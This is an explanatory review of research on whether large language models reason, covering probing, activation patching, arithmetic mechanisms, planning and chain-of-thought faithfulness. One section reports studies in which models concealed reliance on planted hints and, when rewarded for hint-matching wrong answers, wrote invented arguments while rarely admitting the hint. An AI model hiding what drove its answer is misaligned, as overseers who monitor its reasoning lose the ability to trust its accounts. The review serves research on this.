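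Probing means training a simple classifier to read some quantity from the activations. In the problem about Maya, who has 12 apples, gives away 5 and buys 3, a researcher might look for the 7 apples she has left before buying more. They would run the model on thousands of similar problems, record the activations just after the step where apples are given away, and train the probe to output the number left. If the probe is accurate on new problems, the activations contain that number.

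The 7 may still be a by-product that the model doesn't use to reach its answer. A powerful probe might also find the 12 and the 5 and do the subtraction itself, so researchers keep probes simple and often compare the results with those from an untrained network.

In a causal intervention, a researcher changes the model's activations and observes what happens to the answer. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a second problem, in which Maya has 8 apples left, and copies the activations from one place in that run into the original run. If the answer changes from 10 to 11, the answer depends on something in the copied activations. To check that this is the number left, and not the number given away, the researcher can copy from several problems that reach 8 in different ways. The answer has to change to the predicted number, because damaging a network at random also produces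 wrong answers.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used interventions to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When asked to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

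Single neurons often seem to have several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained an approximation of the network that is easier to interpret. It has 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. For each prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others. In this graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" a more likely answer.

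The graph describes the approximation, so the researchers checked it against the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, replacing the Texas features should not have changed its answer.

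The graph also contained direct links from Dallas to Austin, so the model was inferring the answer and recalling it through a shortcut at the same time.

Another example is closer to what people usually mean by reasoning. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, severe abdominal pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the word wasn't in the prompt. When researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits an alternative diagnosis it had also represented.

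Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. These cases show that a commercial LLM can take intermediate steps when it solves a problem. They don't show how often it does, and neither does the one-quarter figure, which measures how often the method works.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit. For 36 + 59, one group of features put the sum near 92, and another gave a last digit of 5, because 6 + 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model produced an explanation that described the school method of carrying the 1.

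This method can give exact answers. Different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so the last digit and an estimate less than 5 away from the sum are enough to identify it. A worse estimate should produce an answer that has the right last digit but is wrong by 10 or more. Researchers could look for this pattern in the model's mistakes.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a list of citations, it helped predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A memorised year would not have changed in this way, so the model had learned a small piece of addition that it could use in very different contexts.

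### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gives a less favourable account of how four other LLMs, including Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, do arithmetic. The models had to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps. The researchers first used patching to find which parts of the network affected the answer. They then used probes and found that, in Llama3-8B, the answer could be read only at the last token, in the second half of the layers.

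In those layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to calculate correctly. Each typically responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made all the answers in that range more likely. The researchers call this kind of rule a heuristic, and matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one.

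Roughly, the score of a possible answer $t$ to a problem with the numbers $x$ and $y$ is a sum over neurons:

$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_n r_n(x, y)\, w_n(t)$$

where $r_n$ is how strongly neuron $n$ responds to the problem and $w_n(t)$ is how much it favours the answer $t$. Suppose there were only three neurons, each adding one point to the answers that fit its rule:

| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
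|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The answer 158 gets the highest total, even though no single rule identifies it. The real network has thousands of such neurons, and some of them pass information to later layers instead of favouring answers directly.

To test this account, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems to which the heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more.

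The researchers conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. Their evidence against memorisation is strong. About half a million pairs of whole numbers have a sum of 1,000 or less, but the researchers identified only 3,200 important neurons for addition in Llama3-8B, too few to cover every pair if each neuron stored one sum. Whether the models use an algorithm depends partly on how the mechanism is described. Claude's estimate of the sum and its calculation of the last digit would also look like two heuristics to someone studying single neurons, yet together they can determine the sum exactly.

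The result also depends on how these models split numbers into tokens. Llama3 treats every number up to 1,000 as one token, so its input doesn't contain the separate digits that people use in written subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a separate token for each digit might work differently. A model that can write out its steps could also use the digit-by-digit method taught in school.

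### Whether heuristics can count as reasoning

A collection of heuristics can meet the definition of reasoning in the process sense, though only in a limited way. The network computes partial results that depend on the problem, such as the range and the last digit, and derives its answer from them. But a neuron tuned to results between 150 and 180 is unlikely to help with twelve-digit numbers, whereas written subtraction works on numbers of any length.

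Which part of the problem the model solves with heuristics matters more. Children who memorise that 6 + 9 is 15 and use this in longer calculations can still reason about a word problem. In Maya's problem, getting from 12 − 5 to 7 is calculation, while choosing to subtract is part of the reasoning. The evidence would count more heavily against reasoning if the model also chose its operations by narrow rules, such as "subtract when the word *gives* appears". Nikankin and colleagues didn't test that, because their prompts already contained the operation.

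### Planning before the first step

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied how a model chooses its steps. They trained a model the size of GPT-2, a small LLM from 2019, only on synthetic word problems. Each problem lists relationships between quantities, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, in random order and asks for one of the quantities. The calculations use remainders after division by 23, which keeps the numbers small.

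Many of the quantities in the problems are irrelevant to the question. Suppose X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the question asks for Y. The shortest solution calculates X and then Y, and leaves out E. A solver has to work out what Y depends on before it starts writing so that it can leave out E. The model almost always wrote the shortest solution.

The model trained on problems that needed up to 21 operations. On longer problems, its accuracy fell gradually, from 96.0% at 28 operations to 84.3% at 32. It can't have memorised whole solution patterns, because there are at least 90 trillion patterns with 21 operations and the model has only about 100 million parameters. The researchers also kept the patterns in the test problems out of the training data.

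Probes showed what the model had worked out before it wrote anything. They predicted whether a given quantity was necessary with 99.6% accuracy for problems with 21 operations and 95.5% for problems with 32. Even before the model had read the question, a probe predicted whether one quantity depended on another with about 99% accuracy, compared with 83% for always answering "no".

These results come from probes alone, so they don't prove that the model used the information. Many of the dependencies involve quantities that no solution needs, so the model may encode them without using them. There is better evidence that it uses the list of necessary quantities. When the model wrote an unnecessary step in the harder problems, the probe had usually already misclassified that quantity as necessary. This is consistent with the model following the list, but a direct test would be to swap a necessary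 quantity for an unnecessary one inside the network.

Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with poetry. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a couplet, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active. Changing these features changed the word at the end of the line. The researchers found such planning in about half the poems they examined.

The number of layers also made a large difference in Ye and colleagues' experiment. A wide network with 4 layers solved 27.3% of the problems with 32 operations, while a 20-layer network about half the size solved 87.4%. Probes of the deeper networks showed that later layers were better at identifying necessary quantities several steps away from the question. This suggests that planning in a single pass proceeds layer by layer, so a network with few layers can't plan as many steps.

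Researchers who train a model from scratch know exactly what it has seen, so they can rule out contamination and test it on lengths that are new to it. They also know the correct plan for every problem, which lets them train probes and find the first mistake in a solution. But the model has learned only one kind of problem, in one format, with no need for common sense or ordinary arithmetic. Its training solutions contained only necessary steps, while people's explanations include unnecessary ones. The experiment shows that next-token training can produce hidden planning, but not that an LLM trained on internet text plans in this way. Ye and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply directly to models such as GPT-4.

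### Abstract variables

Some of the best evidence for a more general mechanism comes from a very simple task. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern and the start of a third:

> sun pen sun, hat cup hat, key box …

The pattern here is ABA, so the next word is "key". Under the other pattern, ABB, it would be "box". The researchers used random words, so associations between particular words couldn't help, and the model was right 95% of the time.

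The researchers found three groups of attention heads that worked in sequence. Heads in early layers compared the words within each example and marked the last one as an A or a B. Heads in the middle layers used these marks to predict whether an A or a B should come next. Heads in later layers then looked up which word had that role in the unfinished example.

The patching test was cleverly designed. The second prompt was "pen sun sun, cup hat hat, box key …", which follows ABB, so its correct answer is also "key". If the heads simply carried words from one prompt to the other, patching should leave the answer as "key". If they carried the role, the first prompt should now behave as if its pattern were ABB, and the model should move towards "box", which is the right answer to neither prompt. The researchers measured this as

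$$s = \big[f^*(\text{box}) - f^*(\text{key})\big] - \big[f(\text{box}) - f(\text{key})\big]$$

where $f$ is the model's score for a word before patching and $f^*$ its score afterwards. A small set of heads produced the predicted shift. Switching off the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while switching off other heads in the same layers had little effect until almost all were gone.

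The marks weren't perfectly abstract, because they still carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why the content of a problem affects how well LLMs reason about it. It might also help explain why planning gets harder when random strings replace familiar names, but nobody has tested that.

Yang and colleagues see their result as evidence against describing LLMs as approximate retrieval engines. It shows that Llama3-70B can apply a rule to combinations of words it has never seen. But Nikankin and colleagues also found a bag of heuristics in the same model. It therefore seems to use abstract roles in one task and narrow numerical patterns in another, and neither result justifies a general claim about how LLMs reason.

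The training data may determine which mechanism a network learns. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the same patterns. In some training sets, each word always had the same role, so a network could succeed by memorising roles. Networks trained on these sets were almost always right on similar problems, but swapping the internal marks for A and B hardly ever changed their answers. The same swap changed the answers 98% of the time in networks trained without this regularity, so high accuracy did not show which mechanism a network had learned.

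The difference could also show up in behaviour. With a vocabulary of only 100 words, networks that had learned fixed roles failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles, though networks with larger vocabularies handled the change. Training on more varied rules also helped. With 100 words, the swap changed 5% of answers after training on two rules and 95% after ten. Even networks without attention heads developed abstract roles if the data was varied enough. But the small networks reproduced only part of the mechanism in Llama3-70B, and Li and Webb say it is unclear how far their account extends to large models.

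### One direction for reasoning and memory

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a broader difference between reasoning and recall. They took questions that mostly need reasoning, such as word problems, and questions that mostly need memory, such as the capital of a country. For each group they averaged the activations at the end of the question, and then subtracted one average from the other:

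$$r^{(l)} = \bar{h}^{(l)}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{h}^{(l)}_{\text{memory}}$$

The result is a direction in the space of possible activations. Adding a multiple of it to the activations, giving $h^{(l)} + \alpha r^{(l)}$, makes them look more like those for a reasoning question if $\alpha$ is positive, or a memory question if $\alpha$ is negative.

In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, pushing them towards reasoning usually improved scores on reasoning questions. Llama3-8B went from 49.0% to 53.1% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Some gains were much larger, but Mistral-7B gained about a point or less. Pushing towards memory lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers, than on the original GSM8K problems. A slight push towards memory raised GSM8K scores a little. Hong and colleagues infer that the models may have been answering some leaked GSM8K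 questions from memory.

That would fit the other evidence of contamination, but GSM-Symbolic also has larger numbers than GSM8K. If pushing the model towards memory disrupts arithmetic, it should disrupt harder arithmetic more, whether or not test problems leaked into the training data. Repeating the test on variants with numbers the same size as GSM8K's would distinguish the two explanations.

The direction may also represent something narrower than reasoning, such as calculation, since most of the reasoning questions involve calculation and most of the memory questions don't. But the same direction separated the two kinds of question in several subjects and languages, and programming tasks, which need both abilities, fell near the middle. Even if the researchers' label is right, the direction seems only to make a model more likely to work an answer out, and it doesn't reveal the steps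 involved. The researchers also note that they tested only fairly small models and problems with short answers.

### Larger models and long chains of thought

Most of these experiments explain how a network chooses one token, but a reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) points out that standard interventions usually change isolated positions in a text, and proposes following their effects across a sequence of tokens. But it studies ordinary LLMs prompted to write their steps, not reasoning models.

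Other work from 2026 is still modest in scale. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes probes and interventions on models with up to 8 billion parameters that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. A simple linear calculation could turn these lists back into readable steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) cites probes that predict whether an intermediate step is correct, but a model that contains this information might not use it.

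There is also direct evidence that findings from short problems generalise poorly to long ones. Liu and colleagues interrupted reasoning models partway through their chains of thought and asked for an immediate answer. They scored, from 0 to 1, how often the models were right before the answer had appeared in the text. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.53 on English grade-school problems and 0.06 on AIME problems. Much of the work on easy problems can therefore happen inside the network before the model writes it down, but the model seems to need the written steps on hard ones, so no single pass contains the whole solution.

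The findings on short problems probably extend to individual steps of a long solution. A model that is halfway through a proof still has to recall facts, add numbers and keep track of which object has which role, and it would be odd if it used entirely different mechanisms for this. The findings don't explain how a model chooses an approach, notices that the approach isn't working and tries another. Nobody has traced such a decision through a frontier model's long chain of thought the way Lindsey and colleagues traced the step from Dallas to Texas. The premise about internal process therefore has good support for some short tasks in particular models, but for research mathematics it still rests mainly on how hard the results would be to explain without it.

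## Whether the written chain of thought is evidence of reasoning

A model writes a chain of thought the same way it writes any other text, and training usually rewards only the final answer. The text may therefore not be an accurate record of the process inside the network, which researchers have found hard to trace. Whether it is evidence of reasoning depends on how it is connected to the answer.

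### Four properties

A chain of thought *helps* if the model is right more often with it than without it. It is *valid* if each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. The answer *depends* on it if changing the chain's content would change the answer. It is *faithful* if it describes what determined the answer.

Each property can hold without the others. Maya has 12 apples, gives away 5 and buys 3, and a model writes one of these before answering:

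| Text | Circumstances | The only property that holds |
|---|---|---|
| A row of dots | The model is right more often after dots, or after any other symbol | It helps |
| "12 − 5 = 7, and 7 + 3 = 10." | The model had memorised the 10 and would have given it anyway | It is valid |
| "12 − 5 = 8, and 8 + 3 = 11. I checked by counting." | The model copies the 11 and has checked nothing | The answer depends on it |
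| "A note in the prompt says 9, so I'll say 9." | The model would have followed the note without writing this | It is faithful |

The premise about internal process holds only if the model takes relevant steps and its answer depends on them. Anyone can check whether a written chain is valid by reading it, but testing whether the answer depends on it takes an experiment. Faithfulness is the hardest to test, because researchers need an independent way to find out what determined the answer. A model whose chain fails every test may still be reasoning, since the steps may happen inside the network.

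### What extra tokens add

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a long list of swaps. Each swap acts on the order that the previous swap left. A network with four layers can do many calculations at once, but only four rounds one after another. If it writes down the order of the cups after each swap, the next pass starts from that result, so a hundred written steps add at least a hundred rounds.

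Complexity theorists have shown that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. On a standard assumption, this class excludes tracking the cups and finding out whether two points in a network are connected. A transformer can solve such problems with a long enough chain of thought.

Dots can't carry a result back to the first layer, because they are the same whatever the network has calculated. But later layers can use what earlier layers calculated at each dot, so dots give the network more room for parallel work without adding any rounds.

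*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that the extra computation filler dots allow can matter. The model had to determine whether any three items in a list add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do. A list of 12 items has 66 pairs, and a network can use different dots to add up different pairs, then check whether a third item completes one.

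"Let's Think Dot by Dot" trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters from scratch, using dots in place of a written chain of thought. On lists of 12 three-digit items, the model got 100% right with dots and 66%, close to chance, without them, even though the version without dots trained for five times as long. When the researchers froze the network, retrained only its last attention layer and varied the number of dots, accuracy rose with the number of dots, so the network was doing useful computation at them.

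The model learned to use dots only when half its training examples had written-out pair sums in place of the dots. When trained on dots alone, it did no better than with no dots. When trained with chains in which each step depended on the last, it learned to use dots in at most one of nine runs. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots.

Some larger general-purpose LLMs now answer modestly more accurately when given text with no relevant content before the answer, even without special training. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 counting tokens between the question and the answer raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6% on questions that involve adding two facts. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 61% to 70% on another two-step task.

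When a task requires serial computation, the chain has to carry results from one pass to the next, but not necessarily in readable English. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating the tokens as the stored state of a computation, which may differ from what they mean to a reader. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) supports this with an experiment in which removing everything except numbers and symbols from the chains made little difference. Replacing the numbers with special tokens that people can't read improved results on five-digit multiplication but worsened them on problems with larger numbers to store.

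### Written steps that make things worse

If a chain of thought adds rounds of computation, it should help most on problems that need many steps. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found the opposite on logic problems. They built a dataset of 23 million logical statements with computer-checked proofs. They then trained existing LLMs to say whether a statement is true, some by writing the proof first and others by answering directly. The models were trained on statements with proofs no longer than the median and tested on statements that needed longer proofs.

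Writing the proof usually helped when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short, but it hurt performance on narrow families of statements with long proofs. On the family with the deepest proofs, which concerned the pigeonhole principle, a model with 7 billion parameters did up to 50 percentage points better when it answered directly.

The models that wrote proofs made fewer ordinary mistakes, but on long problems they often never reached an answer. This is partly a failure of execution, like the failures on long puzzles. Two of the researchers suggest in *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), the Kempner Institute's summary of the work, that long traces dilute the information the model needs. A true-or-false answer doesn't require a proof, so a model that answers directly may find a shortcut that works throughout a narrow family of problems. The models learned from fixed proofs, and reinforcement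 learning might have taught them to write shorter ones or to stop.

### Irrelevant traces in mazes

Kambhampati's group tested whether the steps have to be about the problem at all. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace came from A*, a standard search algorithm that always explores next the cell with the lowest value of

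$$f = g + h$$

where $g$ is the distance travelled to the cell and $h$ is an estimate of the distance left. Because A* has exact rules, a program can check every line of a trace.

For some models, the researchers swapped the traces around, so that each maze came with the trace of an unrelated one.

| Mazes | Traces in training | Mazes solved | Valid traces among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0% | – |
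| No loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| No loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% |

Training on irrelevant traces helped at least as much as training on correct ones. Reinforcement learning then raised the score of the model trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1% on mazes with random walls, while the share of its traces that were valid fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The researchers count a trace as invalid if it contains even one mistake, so an invalid trace may still be mostly right. But a fall that large shows that accuracy can improve while the steps get worse.

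The result shows that a trace can help even when its steps are invalid, but a model trained on correct traces may still use their content. Swapping the traces changes the training, and training only on irrelevant traces strongly encourages a model to ignore their content. Such a model may use the traces much as Pfau and colleagues' model used dots. Training on an equal number of dots could test this.

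Another of their results suggests that the models do use correct traces. When a small share of the traces were swapped for irrelevant ones, accuracy fell, and it recovered only as the share grew large. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that traces need to be consistent rather than meaningful. But if the models had ignored the traces' content, a few irrelevant ones should have done little harm.

### Changing steps in a finished chain

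Researchers can test dependence more directly by editing a chain that a model has already written. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much its confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too. The score for a step is the average size of the two effects:

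$$\tfrac12\Big(\big|P(c,s)-P(c,s')\big| + \big|P(c',s)-P(c',s')\big|\Big)$$

Here $P$ is the probability of the original answer, $c$ is the earlier steps, $s$ is the step itself, and a dash marks an altered version. If altering a step lowers the probability from 95% to 94% in the first test and leaves it unchanged in the second, the score is 0.005. The researchers call steps at or below that score decorative.

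The study tested eleven models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. In some of these steps, the model appeared to check its own work. Removing the lowest-scoring half of a chain barely affected accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

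The method probably overstates how much of the chain is decorative. An early step may matter only because of what the model builds on it later. If the model can't yet answer at that point, its confidence is low whether or not the step is correct, so the step scores near zero. Pruning a finished chain has a similar weakness, because the remaining steps contain results the model may have reached through the removed ones. The retraining experiment avoids this problem. After learning from pruned chains, Nemotron3-Nano-30B wrote 488 tokens per MATH problem instead of 732 and still got 88% right, so at least a third of what it had been writing was unnecessary.

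A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the altered step or noticed the error and corrected it.

### Copying errors and correcting them

Having the model continue a partial solution helps to distinguish these explanations. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to grade-school math problems, some with a wrong sum, and had them finish. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and gives half away. He has 56 before giving any away, but the altered solution had 54. GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27.

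| Model | Correct beginning | Beginning with a wrong sum |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

With 100 problems per test, differences of a few points mean little, but the pattern is clear. The small models' answers depended heavily on the written reasoning, which made them less accurate. Larger models mostly recovered from planted errors, and Gemini 3 Flash corrected a planted figure of $89 to $33. So dependence alone isn't a sign of good reasoning, which requires relying on correct steps and rejecting wrong ones.

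von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted nine open reasoning models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, in the middle of their own chains. They inserted a wrong step, an invented fact, random characters or a paragraph of Wikipedia, among other things, and sampled eight continuations each time. The models usually still reached the right answer. QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps in a row.

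After an interruption, the models wrote more sentences expressing doubt, such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and then returned to the problem. Early in a logic problem, adding "Wait" after the start of an unrelated chain raised the recovery rate by about 20 points. This is good evidence that the models respond to the text of their chains, because a model that ignored the text would not need to correct it.

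However, a paraphrase that kept the meaning caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. It removed most expressions of doubt. The models continued in the same confident style, and seven of the nine wrote shorter chains. The wording of the steps therefore has effects separate from their content.

The problems were also easy for most of these models, since von Recum and colleagues kept only those that every model had solved, including a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A larger model could have recovered by solving the problem again from the beginning. It might not detect the error on a problem at the limit of its ability.

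### Hints that models don't mention

In 2025, Anthropic tested the faithfulness of chains of thought by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. It looked at cases where the hint had influenced the model's answer. In these cases, the hint appeared in only 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought and 39% of DeepSeek R1's. Chains that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

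Reinforcement learning on hard mathematics and coding problems made an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet more faithful, but its faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. It learned to choose them over 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings it wrote that it was using the hints in less than 2% of cases. It often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

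The exact percentages are less certain than the overall finding. Someone has to judge whether a chain relies on a hint or only mentions it. When the hint is correct, a model may also have worked out the answer itself on its second attempt, in which case there is no reliance on the hint to report. Anthropic acknowledges that the questions were easy enough that the models may not have needed a chain of thought.

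*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful chains on ordinary questions, even without planted hints. It finds that reasoning models are more faithful, but not entirely so. A chain can also be accurate but leave out something important. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that separates faithfulness from monitorability for this reason.

These findings matter a great deal for detecting misbehaviour by reading chains of thought, but less for deciding whether models reason. A model that follows a hint is taking a shortcut supplied by the experimenter, and its failure to mention the hint doesn't show what it does without a shortcut. But the invented arguments show that a model can write a plausible derivation that played no part in its answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described carrying the 1.

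### The case against calling it thinking

In a position paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Kambhampati and colleagues argue against treating a model's intermediate tokens as an explanation that a person can read and trust. They say that this practice has little evidence behind it, gives users false confidence and sends researchers in unproductive directions. They accept that the tokens improve accuracy, and they don't object to research on how the tokens help the model.

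The warning about trust is well supported. In one of their group's studies, people who saw a chain of thought or a summary of it became more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was right. In another, people had the most trouble following the long R1 traces that worked best for training other models. Their advice to check the solution itself is sound whether or not the chain reflects the model's reasoning.

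Their account of why the tokens work is weaker. They suggest, as a speculation, that a chain is a learned addition $A$ to the prompt $T$ that makes a correct answer more likely:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid T + A) > P(\text{correct} \mid T)$$

A row of dots and a flawless proof can both satisfy this inequality. It therefore restates that the chain helps, without ruling out that it helps because its steps are right. They also argue that when a model writes "aha", nothing has changed except one more token in its context. That is true, but the effect of adding "Wait" shows that one more token can change what the model does next.

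The usual reply is that experiments on small, specially trained models may not describe frontier ones. Every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that negative findings might not carry over. The reply has some force against the maze experiment, because its models had not been trained on ordinary language and the experimenters trained them on irrelevant traces. A frontier model learns from chains that it generated itself, and reinforcement learning strengthens those that lead to right answers, so it can also strengthen steps that help. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they retrained Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on ordinary language, but they again supplied the traces.

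The reply doesn't account for the other evidence. Kimi-K2.6 is a very large model, and about a third of its steps had almost no measurable effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a leading commercial model when its chains of thought left out the hints. There is also little reason to expect reinforcement learning alone to make chains of thought faithful. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine that the chances of it encouraging faithful chains were "not very high".

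OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish their models' full chains of thought, so outsiders can't settle whether the chains are evidence of reasoning in the strongest models. The companies could test this by taking problems that a model solves only with a chain, changing one intermediate result, and seeing whether the model corrects it or reaches the answer that the changed result implies. Either outcome would show that the model was using the step. If the model gave its original answer without correcting the change, it probably wasn't using the step.

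Proofs avoid much of this difficulty because their steps are part of the answer and a checker can test each one. A proof that passes Lean's checks is valid whether or not the model's chain of thought was faithful. But the checks don't show how the model found the proof, which a faithful chain would help to explain.

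## Unfamiliar rules, analogies and new games

Neither a correct answer nor a sensible chain of thought shows how widely a model's method applies. To find out, researchers give models problems that are new in some respect:

| What is new | Example | What a solver can still use |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | A chess position that nobody has played | The rules, the vocabulary and the method |
| The vocabulary | A planning problem with random strings for names | The rules and the method |
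| A rule | Addition in base 9 | The procedure of adding and carrying, but not remembered sums |
| The whole task | A game without instructions | Very general knowledge, such as that objects can move and collide |

A task that is unfamiliar to people may be common in a model's training data. Most people have never added numbers in base 16, but programmers use it constantly, so the internet has many examples. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) describes an experiment that gave children aged seven to nine, adults and four LLMs the same puzzles in Latin letters, Greek letters and an invented list of symbols. Few children of that age know the Greek alphabet, but it certainly appeared many times in the models' training data, so only the order of the invented list was new to every participant.

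### Addition in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues ran an early and influential test of how LLMs handle changed rules. They took 11 tasks that LLMs could do, such as adding numbers and running short programs, and changed a rule in each to create what they called counterfactual tasks.

"Reasoning or Reciting?" defines a task as a function $f_w(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ is the set of conditions, such as the number base. Most tests of generalisation change $x$. A counterfactual task changes $w$ and keeps the general procedure $f$, so a model that has learned the procedure should do about as well as under the usual conditions.

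Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens. Adding 36 and 47 starts with 6 + 7, which is thirteen, or one nine and four left over. The last digit is therefore 4, and the 1 carries. Then 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 84. In base 10 it would be 83. A solver that understands carrying only needs to carry at nine instead of ten, but one that has memorised that 6 + 7 ends in 3 will get the last digit wrong.

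A model might also fail because it overlooked the instruction to use base 9. To check this, Wu and colleagues asked separately for the number that comes after a given one. In base 9, 40 comes after 38. These are GPT-4's results on two-digit addition when told to think step by step, with the results of the check in the last column:

| Base | Addition, no examples | Addition, 16 worked examples | Next number |
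|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100% |

GPT-4 usually interpreted base 9 correctly, so misunderstanding the base does not explain most of its mistakes in addition. It added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. A general procedure for carrying would not be more accurate in common bases, so GPT-4 was probably relying partly on memorised sums.

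Wu and colleagues emphasise that a gap remained even with 16 worked examples. But the examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 by 50 points without any further training, bringing it close to the model's score on the much simpler check. Whether the examples taught GPT-4 the procedure or only reminded it, the model could do more than its first score suggested.

GPT-4 failed more clearly on some of the other tasks. In a chess task, the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, and the model had to say whether a sequence of four opening moves was legal. Its accuracy fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although it could always say where the pieces now started. In another task, the model had to work out what a program would print in an imaginary version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 24.8%.

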